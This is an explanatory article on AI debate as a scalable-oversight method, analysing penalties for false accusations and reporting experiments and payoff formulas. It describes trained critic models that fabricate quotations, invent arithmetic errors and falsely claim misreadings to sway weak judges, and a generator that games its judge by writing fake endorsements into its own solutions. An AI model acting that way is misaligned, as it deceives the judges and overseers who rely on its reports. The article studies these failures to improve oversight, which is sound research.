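# Penalising false accusations of deception in adversarial AI oversight

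## What is a false accusation in an AI debate, and why might it need its own penalty?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Researchers call the problem of giving such systems reliable feedback scalable oversight. In a debate, two systems argue against each other, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. A debater can win by giving a good answer or by persuading the judge that the other debater's answer is bad. To persuade the judge, it may accuse the other side of saying something false, misrepresenting something or lying. Some of these accusations are false. It is hard to decide what a debater should lose for making a false accusation, because the judge who would impose the penalty is the same judge who needed help evaluating the answers.

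### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries to win, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's running example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out, so the judge does not have to think of passports independently.

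AI debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater gives a wrong count of the primes below some enormous number, and must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The judge cannot count them, but can test whether any single number is prime. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n rounds of halving. An opponent who falsely accuses an honest debater also loses, because the count for whichever half it disputes is correct and the final test goes against it.

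*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's expected payoff as the probability that the verifier accepts its case, and the second's as one minus that probability. If a suitable protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time.

Both results assume a judge who can settle whatever point is left at the end. Without one, the claim about lies gives no protection against false accusations, because a false accusation is itself an untrue statement that somebody has to refute. The hope holds only if the accuser is right or the judge notices when it is wrong. Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty and imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. That debater cannot then switch to new complaints about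 other lines, and the dispute may shrink to a step that an outsider can check. The researchers expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge such disputes well. In their own first experiment, two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and six pixels chosen this way raised its accuracy from 59.4% (for random pixels) to 88.9%. But the experiment could not test how well false accusations are judged, because every pixel was genuine and the players could say nothing else during play.

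More recent experiments often give the two sides different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a generator solve mathematics problems and a critic argue that the solution was wrong. They ran a weaker judge eight times on each debate. The generator's reward r was its share of the votes and the critic's was 1 − r, so a split of six to two gave them 0.75 and 0.25. In the 2018 design the debaters may agree with each other. Here, if the solution is correct and the judge recognises this, the critic has no honest way to get any reward. If it concedes and all eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0. If it invents a flaw, it gets 0.25 when it sways two votes and still gets 0 when it sways none. The judge rules on the final answer and not separately on the accusation, so a false accusation carries no penalty of its own. With a weakened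 judge, the critic learned to fabricate quotations and to claim falsely that the generator had misread the problem.

A better scoring rule could discourage false accusations without a special penalty, but only if the judge marks the accuser down for making them. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but improves the odds of winning. They suggest that the judge award a score anywhere between −1 and 1, so that a gamble which lowers the average score also lowers the reward. However, if the judge ignores a false accusation, the score stays the same, and if the judge believes it, the score moves in the accuser's favour. They also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading conduct once the other player has exposed it, even if the original question stays open. This rewards true accusations, but it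 also rewards false ones that the judge believes.

Another remedy is to let the critic agree with the generator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes such a critic and likens it to a verifier rather than an advocate. Whether a trained critic actually agrees still depends on the reward it gets for agreeing.

### What an accuser has to prove

An accusation of error ("your answer is wrong") is the simplest of the three. The accuser needs to show a fact that contradicts the answer or a step in the reasoning that does not follow, regardless of what the other debater believed.

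To assess an accusation of misrepresentation, a judge has to compare what the debater said with the thing being described, and so needs access to both. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates about articles that the judge could not read, and supplied a tool that checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the article. The tool catches made-up quotations but not genuine ones that create a false impression. Philosophers call a true but misleading statement a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. To show that Mary was being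 deceptive, an accuser must establish what her answer led the listener to believe and that this belief was false, which a quotation checker cannot do.

Proving that someone lied takes much more than proving that they were wrong. Under the traditional but contested definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied. An accuser who proves that an answer is wrong must therefore still establish that the speaker believed it was false and intended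 someone else to believe it.

Nobody has a dependable way to tell whether an AI system is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from being wrong and from stating a known falsehood with no intent to deceive. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions, and a prompt can sometimes change what the model believes instead of inducing it to lie. Both problems carry over to debate. If the experimenter assigns a debater the wrong answer to defend, it may be unclear whether the debater is lying or following instructions. If a debater contradicts what it said in another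 conversation, its belief may have changed in between.

One approach is to measure beliefs first. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and treats accuracy, the match between beliefs and facts, separately. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models, five times each, and then reworded them. They discarded every question on which any model was inconsistent under the rewording, which left 145. An accuser would therefore have struggled to say what at least one of the models believed on more than half of these 300 questions, though factual questions may well give steadier results.

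The accuser in a debate also has less evidence than the experimenter. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, each debater reasoned in private text that neither the judge nor its opponent could see. Irving and colleagues had considered giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. They thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". A debater with that access could detect that its opponent was lying but be unable to prove it to a judge who cannot read activations.

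### Failed, false and bad-faith accusations

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A town council wants to know whether a footbridge can stay open. The generator has read a long inspection report and says yes. It quotes the inspector as finding "no cracks", cites a strain reading from the north cable, calculates a safe load and mentions a second inspection in May. The critic makes four accusations:

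- The generator altered the quotation, because the report has "no new cracks". The judge looks up the page and agrees.
- The generator cited the strain reading although it knew that a later one had replaced it. This is true, but the critic cannot show what the generator knew, and the judge dismisses the charge.
- The load calculation is wrong. In fact it is right, but the judge cannot follow it and believes the critic.
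- The generator made up the May inspection. The judge finds it in an appendix.

| | Judge upholds the accusation | Judge rejects the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| **Accusation is true** | The altered quotation | The outdated strain reading: failed, but not false |
| **Accusation is untrue** | The load calculation: false, but not failed | The May inspection: false and failed |

A failed accusation is one the judge does not uphold, whether or not it is true, which covers the whole right-hand column. A false accusation is an untrue one, whatever the judge decides, which covers the bottom row. The complaint about the strain reading is a hard legitimate challenge, meaning a true or well-grounded accusation that the judge may well reject because it is difficult to show.

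A bad-faith accusation is a false one made by a debater that knows it is untrue or has no grounds for it. It has no cell of its own because it depends on why the critic spoke. A critic that misread the load formula made an honest mistake, while one that saw the calculation was sound and attacked it anyway was bluffing. The judge would need evidence of what the critic believed to tell these apart, and evidence of belief was also missing when the critic accused the generator of knowing better. A rule that punishes only bad faith therefore requires the judge to decide whether the accuser was deliberately deceptive, which is the hardest kind of charge to prove.

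A judge in a live debate knows only its own verdicts, which are the columns of the table. If it penalises every failed accusation, it penalises the critic as much for the strain reading as for the May inspection, and still rewards the critic for the false complaint about the load calculation. Researchers with an answer key can also see the rows, at least for accusations of error, but debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key.

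Designers of a debate can set the penalty for a failed accusation, which is the amount a debater loses compared with staying silent. If the penalty is zero, a debater has an incentive to bluff whenever the judge might believe it. If the penalty is very high, the debater stops bluffing but also withholds legitimate accusations, such as the one about the strain reading, for fear of the penalty. Lawyers and political theorists call this second effect chilling. Someone can later find a bluff by auditing the transcript, but a withheld accusation leaves no trace. Chilling also affects some accusations more than others. A debater that has caught an altered quotation risks little even under a harsh penalty, since the judge can look up the page. A debater that has caught a deliberate lie risks the full penalty, though overseers presumably most want to hear about deliberate lies.

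### What debate experiments measure

Most of the experimental evidence concerns accusations of error. Carro and colleagues point out that debate experiments have mostly used questions with known answers and treated defending the incorrect answer as "lying". This counts a debater as a liar even if it sincerely believes the wrong answer it defends, and as honest if it argues for the right answer without believing it.

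Research on AI oversight can use the word "deception" without measuring what a system believes or intends. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure of how far a method favours truth-telling over deception. The measure is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer when an AI system argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer when the system argues for that one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. This is a sensible measure of whether a system gains an advantage by arguing for the truth. But the "deceptive" system is one that the experimenters have instructed to defend a wrong answer, and the formula does not include its beliefs or intentions. Kenton and colleagues likewise scored their 2026 debates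 on whether the final answer was correct, and left the link to deception for future work.

Carro and colleagues came closer to studying lying in the ordinary sense, because they knew which side each model favoured before it argued. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own positions, which gives some support to the original hope for debate. In direct comparisons, however, another model rated arguments higher when they went against the debater's beliefs, particularly for clarity and relevance. The experiment did not test whether a debater could catch its opponent in a lie. Researchers have tested accusations of deliberate deception far less than accusations of error, so a penalty that works for invented mistakes in mathematics may not work for accusations of lying.

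## Do AI critics trained to win make false accusations?

AI critics trained to win do make false accusations, but how often is much less clear. The fullest evidence comes from the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind. Their critic learned to bluff, most blatantly when the judge was weak, but the debates still made the generator better at mathematics. How much a penalty for false accusations could add depends partly on why the generator improved even though the critic bluffed.

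### Training a critic against a weaker judge

The DeepMind team wanted to know whether a critic could prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the mistakes of whatever scores it instead of getting better at its task. They trained a single language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both the generator, "Alice", and the critic, "Bob". Alice solved problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students, and Bob argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it didn't learn as the debaters improved. Working alone, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

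Each debater's reward was the number of the judge's eight votes it won. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the debaters' results, not to train them. For comparison, they also trained one generator with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards based directly on the answer key. The answer-key version shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

On problems held back from training, the generator reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic added (debate), and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate's gain of about two percentage points is small, though it closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

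They put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with one, its accuracy held steady. Someone training a model on a task with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop there, so a method that keeps its gains has value beyond the two points.

In transcripts from training without a critic, the generator began writing imaginary endorsements into its own solutions. In one problem about a secretary's pile of letters, it gave a wrong answer, 128, and added notes in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge followed the reasoning easily. The real judge accepted the answer. The rate of this kind of impersonation was about 90% when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% by 60%. In the debates, the generator did not pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared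 a problem flawed.

But debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the generator's accuracy also collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic also lost reward for formatting its private reasoning incorrectly, but never specifically for saying something untrue.

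A word limit applies to true and false accusations alike. It may hinder true ones more, because explaining a subtle mistake may take more words than inventing a flaw. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and say they would like a less restrictive way to balance the game.

### How the critic stopped conceding

The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it that its first duty was to the truth, that it should confirm correct solutions, and that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic could find no mistake, it was to direct the judge to the part most worth checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

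Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Late in training, it rarely did, even when its prompt instructed it to, because it received no reward for conceding.

Near the peak, about three in four of the generator's solutions had the right final answer, so a critic that rarely concedes must have spent most of its late turns arguing against right answers. Those critiques weren't necessarily all false. Some may have pointed to a real gap in the reasoning behind a correct answer, and others may have asked the judge to check a step without calling it wrong. But any critique that told the judge a correct answer was wrong was a false accusation, whatever the critic believed.

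With the ordinary judge, the critic settled on two main strategies. One was to point out steps the generator really had skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. The other was to object to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The first strategy can mislead the judge even when the complaint is accurate. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer. If the critic says "this step lacks a justification, so the answer is wrong", it may be right about the step but wrong about the answer. A rule that checks only whether the justification is missing would allow the accusation.

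Two of the published transcripts show the difference between a good accusation and a bluff. In one, the generator was looking for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for one quantity and calculated its answer as though the quantity could reach that bound. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that the quantity could not reach the bound, because an equation that needed three real solutions would then have only one. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

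In the other, the generator had to find when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and it gave a correct solution that dealt with a special case separately. The critic called this treatment contradictory and told the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge again did the algebra and this time rejected the accusation. Both critiques opened confidently and claimed to have found a single error that changed the outcome, so the judge had to do the mathematics to tell them apart.

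### What happened when the judge could check less

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and telling it to answer in fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They wanted to imitate a judge that has to rely on what the debaters tell it.

The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It routinely used the made-up quotations and false claims of misreading described earlier, emphasised with bold type and capital letters, instead of discussing the mathematics. Its valid critiques almost always concerned copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, even though the researchers had warned it in its prompt that the critic would also look for flaws in correct solutions.

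These accusations should have been among the easiest to check. The judge had the question and the whole solution, so a text search would have exposed a made-up quotation, with no mathematical skill required. The critic got away with fabrication because the judge did not check the quotations, which is a different problem from the hard-to-settle disputes that worried the inventors of debate.

Another result may help explain why bluffs like these became common. When the researchers trained generators without a critic on only a fifth of the problems, the generators' skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than their skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. The same reasoning plausibly applies to critics, since a critic can say "You misread the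 question" about any solution but has to do fresh work to find each real mistake.

The researchers also let the generator reply, and it used bold type, capitals and accusatory language of its own against the critic. In one published exchange, the generator wrote that the critic had misrepresented its argument and that the critique was baseless. Kenton and colleagues do not report how many of these countercharges were justified. They say that neither side behaved as they had hoped.

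The reply still helped. The weakened judge focused more on mathematical details when it could read a reply, and its verdicts stayed accurate for longer. The generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. Even without a reply, debates with a bluffing critic did better than having no critic. With the ordinary judge, an extra round brought no advantage, presumably because that judge already caught most of what a reply would have exposed.

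In another test, the researchers told the debaters to be dishonest. They instructed the generator to give wrong answers, but it soon abandoned the instruction because correct solutions earned more reward. They instructed the critic to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict. At first its critiques were vague and often missed obvious errors. Later, with the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic mistakes and frequently bluffed. Training did not correct this, even though it used the same kind of reward as the generator's. The judge's verdicts were worse than in debates without these instructions, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same.

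### How strong is the evidence of bluffing?

These descriptions of the critic come from what the researchers call a partially automated qualitative analysis. They write that the critic bluffed "routinely" or "frequently" but give no percentages in the main text or the appendices. The 90% figure above refers to the generator's impersonations when it was trained without a critic. The researchers chose the published transcripts to illustrate each behaviour, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate how common each behaviour was.

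The main statistical measure does not show how many correct solutions the judge rejected because the critic had misled it. The researchers scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. The coefficient falls when the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. This makes it useful for detecting reward hacking by either side, but it combines both kinds of error in one number.

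The word "bluff" also covers more than explicit false accusations. In one example that Kenton and colleagues label a bluff, the critic asks the judge to examine the generator's calculus carefully but never says that it is wrong. The Incentive-Aligned prompt recommends something very similar when the critic can find no mistake. A penalty for false accusations might not apply to such a critique, even though it casts doubt on a correct solution.

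The transcripts also don't show what the critic believed, because they include its visible critiques but not the private reasoning that came before them. A wrong objection to the algebra might be an honest mistake, so calling the invented flaws in the mathematics a "bluff" is a reasonable interpretation that the transcripts can't confirm. Fabricated quotations are easier to classify, because a critic that makes up a quotation has no grounds for its accusation, which is enough for bad faith under the definition used here.

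Kenton and colleagues describe similar results from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy again rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse during training. Because the two teams used different models and problems, the false accusations are less likely to be a quirk of one system.

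The DeepMind team offer an explanation for their better results. Before training, the model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, had little left to learn about solving the problems in its easier dataset or judging solutions to them. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the limit also applied to the critic, it may have had too few tokens to find real mistakes, which would increase its incentive to invent them. However, neither experiment tests that factor separately, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the judge until the researchers limited its words.

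### Would an untrained critic be more honest?

If the reward teaches critics to bluff, a developer could train only the generator and have an existing model criticise each solution without further training. Whether this works depends on how much the critic has to improve alongside the generator, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested the question in 2026 without any training. For each problem, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model scored each pair. They then imitated the effect of training by favouring the outputs that scored best, a technique called best-of-N sampling. If a critic draws m critiques at random from a pool of M and keeps the most effective, it ends up with the critique ranked k-th from the bottom with probability

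(k/M)ᵐ − ((k − 1)/M)ᵐ.

The first term is the probability that none of the critiques drawn is better than that one, and the second is the probability that all of them are worse. With 50 critiques and ten draws, the most effective critique is chosen about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. One from the less effective half is chosen about 0.1% of the time.

"Effective" here means only that the critique lowers the judge's confidence in the solution. When the solution is correct, every critique that calls it wrong is false, so this procedure selects the most convincing false accusations. When the solution is wrong, the procedure may select a critique that identifies a real error or one that persuasively describes a made-up error. Optimising the critic could therefore improve debate or damage it.

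On 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made the generator more accurate than optimising against the judge alone. Optimising the critic as well made almost no difference. The Arcadia Alignment team's estimates become noisier as they concentrate on fewer critiques, and the team say they cannot tell whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

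Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train together with the generator. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten answers puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the generator has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. The Arcadia researchers suggest that a stronger critic might matter once the generator has learned to exploit the weaker one. If so, developers who want debate to keep working may have to train their critics to win and deal with the bluffing that follows.

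Critics can also make false accusations without trying to win. To save money, the Arcadia Alignment team ran their debaters without private reasoning. The critic would announce a flaw, decide within a few lines that it was not one, announce another, and eventually find a real mistake. By then the judge was suspicious and inclined to disregard it. This is more carelessness than bluffing, since the critic is thinking aloud, but its false accusations bring a penalty that no designer imposed, because they make the true one harder to believe. The bluffing critic at DeepMind did not face that penalty from one debate to the next, because the judge was frozen and kept no record of the critic's past conduct.

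*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports on critics that were free to agree. A summary of the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, calls the debates non-adversarial. Unlike the critic at DeepMind, these critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they fabricated objections to right ones, especially on visual puzzles. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, debate reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones.

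This suggests that false accusations come mainly from the reward, and that language models do not make them whenever they are asked to criticise. The comparison is not controlled, because the models and tasks differ. But the DeepMind critic fits this explanation, since it also conceded often before training changed its behaviour.

### Judges that stop checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* may also help explain why some judges are easy to bluff. It distinguishes judges that verify a critic's claims from judges that treat them as testimony to summarise. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. The last column below gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic joined the debate. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

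| Debater and judge | Judge checked: solution only | Judge checked: solution and defence | Judge checked: solution and critic's opening | Judge checked: full debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
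| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% | −0.2 |

Debate helped the first three judges, which checked nearly everything with or without a critic. It made no significant difference to the performance of the last two, which checked much less once a critic had spoken. A critic is supposed to give the judge something to check, but for these two judges it took the place of checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only a solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening.

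These numbers are tentative because there were only five pairings, and the programming figures rest on about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. The gain for the first pairing also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The two judges that stopped checking also had critics that were no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate might have failed for that reason alone.

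For the same reason, the judges' failure to check did little harm here. These critics gave their own view of the solution and were about as reliable as the judge, so a judge that believed them lost no accuracy. A critic trained like the one at DeepMind would probably do more damage, because it objects to almost every solution and a judge that believed it would reject correct ones. No experiment has yet tested these judges with such a critic. The closest evidence comes from DeepMind's weakened judge, which the critic could persuade with made-up quotations.

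The studies also seem to disagree about replies. In the research on critics that were free to agree, further rounds after the critic's opening changed almost nothing, and the judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases where debate had helped. In DeepMind's study, a reply helped the weakened judge considerably. This may be because a reply is most useful when the critic has said something false that the judge has not noticed, and an honest critic gives the other side less to correct.

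### Why debate helped although the critic bluffed

A false accusation in training doesn't necessarily teach the generator anything false. Training favours solutions that earn more than the alternatives, so its effect depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose that each solution's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and that without a critic a correct solution and a plausible wrong one each get seven. The generator then has no reason to prefer the correct solution. If a critic exposes a real mistake in the wrong solution, reducing it to two votes, and falsely accuses the correct one, reducing it to five, the correct solution earns 0.625 and the wrong one 0.25. Training therefore pushes the generator towards the correct solution despite the false accusation.

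The bluff becomes harmful when it works as well as the truth. If the judge believes the critic every time, both solutions fall to two votes and the generator is in the same position as at the start. The DeepMind results fit this pattern. With the ordinary judge, bluffs rarely won a majority and accuracy held up. With no word limit, the critic won almost regardless of the solution, and accuracy collapsed. Results with the weakened judge fell in between.

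The DeepMind team accept some lying by the critic. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts, and say that a critic that lies may still be working as intended. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They argue that a solution earns the most confidence by surviving the fiercest opponent. They were nonetheless disappointed by the transcripts, in which the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws.

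A prosecutor would be a closer comparison, since this critic's whole task is to accuse. The argument for tolerating its lies also depends on keeping the critic and generator separate, but in this experiment the same network played both roles. The weights that produce the generator's answers after training were also trained with rewards for made-up quotations. In the same post, the researchers explain that they want to prevent misconduct rewarded in one setting from becoming a general tendency to misbehave. Rewarding the critic's lies might have that effect, but the experiment did not test the generator's honesty elsewhere. Training the critic as a separate network would reduce this concern but would use more memory.

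Tolerating false accusations also makes sense only while nobody acts on what the critic says. Kenton and colleagues mention another use, in which developers would train models by debate and then occasionally run full debates to catch a deployed system misbehaving. Overseers would run those debates to get the critic's accusations, so they could no longer discard its turns. A critic that had learned to object to nearly everything would accuse honest systems along with dishonest ones, and overseers would have to investigate each accusation or start ignoring them. The researchers tried to encourage the critic to be more honest by allowing draws and by rewarding it for leading the judge to the true verdict, but neither change worked well.

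## How does the cost of a failed accusation decide which accusations are made?

A debater trained to maximise its reward will tend to accuse when accusing earns more, on average, than staying silent. Whether a given penalty stops an accusation therefore depends on how likely the judge is to believe it, which is not the same as whether it is true.

### The break-even point

Suppose a debater gains R if the judge upholds its accusation, loses C if the judge rejects it, and gets zero if it says nothing. If q is the chance that the judge upholds the accusation, the debater's expected payoff from accusing is

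qR − (1 − q)C.

This is greater than zero when q(R + C) is greater than C, so the debater accuses when

q > C/(R + C).

With R = 1 and no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any accusation with some chance of success is worth making. If C is also 1, the debater needs a better than even chance of success, and if C is 9, it needs a chance above 90%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to R, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

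The threshold applies to the chance that the judge will believe the accusation, whether or not the accusation is true. At C = 2, the debater needs a chance of about 67%, so it will make a false accusation that the judge would believe 70% of the time and withhold a true one that the judge would believe 60% of the time.

### A judge who makes mistakes

A debater is often unsure whether its accusation is true. Let p be its confidence that it is, s the probability that the judge upholds a true accusation, and f the probability that the judge upholds a false one. An accusation can succeed because it is true and the judge recognises this, or because it is false and the judge gets it wrong. Adding the two gives

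q = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f).

As long as the judge upholds true accusations more often than false ones, the debater accuses when

p > (C/(R + C) − f)/(s − f).

Suppose R = 1 and the judge believes one false accusation in five, so f = 0.2. In the footbridge case, the altered quotation was easy to show, so let s be 0.95 for a lie like that. The outdated strain reading was much harder to show, so let s be 0.6 for that kind.

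At C = 1, the chance of success has to exceed 0.5. For the easily shown lie, the debater must be more than (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.95 − 0.2) = 40% confident. For the hard one, it must be more than (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 75% confident. Doubling the penalty to 2 raises these thresholds to about 62% and 117%. Because the second threshold is above 100%, even a debater that is certain of the hard lie stays silent, since its expected payoff from accusing would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.

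| Loss if the accusation fails (C) | Chance of success needed | Confidence needed, easily shown lie | Confidence needed, hard lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none: even a known bluff pays | none: even a known bluff pays |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | impossible |

The formula also gives the range of penalties that stop deliberate bluffs without deterring a debater that is certain its accusation is true. A debater that knows its accusation is false has p = 0, and it gains nothing on average by bluffing once C reaches Rf/(1 − f), which is 0.25 here. A debater that is certain will accuse as long as C is below Rs/(1 − s), which is 19 for the easily shown lie and 1.5 for the hard one. A penalty between 0.25 and 1.5 therefore works for both lies, but it may still deter a debater that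 is less sure. At C = 1, a debater that is 70% confident of the hard lie says nothing.

This example is optimistic because it uses the same f for both lies. A charge that is hard to prove is often hard to disprove as well, and a judge who can't tell what the generator knew may believe a false charge almost as readily as a true one. If f for the hard lie is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the workable range shrinks to between 1 and 1.5. Within that range, the confidence an accuser needs rises from zero to 100%, so a small mistake in setting the penalty either makes bluffing worthwhile or deters even accusers who are certain. If f is as high as s, no penalty can discourage false accusations more than true ones.

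### When silence already means losing

If the penalty for a failed accusation is losing the debate, a debater that was going to lose anyway risks nothing by making an accusation.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and let w be the debater's chance of winning if it does not accuse. If a successful accusation wins the debate and a failed one loses it, the debater gains R = 1 − w from a success and loses C = w from a failure, so the threshold C/(R + C) equals w. A debater with a 90% chance of winning without an accusation will therefore accuse only if the accusation is more than 90% likely to succeed, while a debater with a 5% chance will make any accusation that is more than 5% likely to succeed.

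A version of debate designed for human players had this weakness. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that dishonest players could exploit ambiguous words. A player might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). There are only four, and the player has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means. The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier version of its opponent that did not yet know which answer would be convenient. An AI system can easily be returned to an earlier state but a person can't, so one suggestion was to have people play in teams of two, with a teammate standing in for the earlier version. The calling side's second player would then try to guess which of two definitions had come from the teammate, and a correct guess would win the debate.

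If the opponents have been consistent, their definitions reveal nothing, but a blind guess is still right half the time. A reader of the proposal noticed that a dishonest team therefore gains by calling a cross-examination as soon as its chance of convincing the judge drops below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. In the terms used here, q is 0.5 and the threshold is w, so the penalty deters only teams that are ahead.

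One of two ways to repair such a rule is to make a failed accusation worse than losing, by subtracting an amount K from the reward. The threshold then becomes (w + K)/(1 + K). To deter an accusation by a team with a 50% chance of guessing right, K has to be at least 0.8 if the team has a 10% chance of winning, and at least 1, equal to the reward for winning, if it has no chance. When a debater's reward is a share of the judge's votes, as in the DeepMind experiment, this repair is possible only if the designers let the reward fall below zero.

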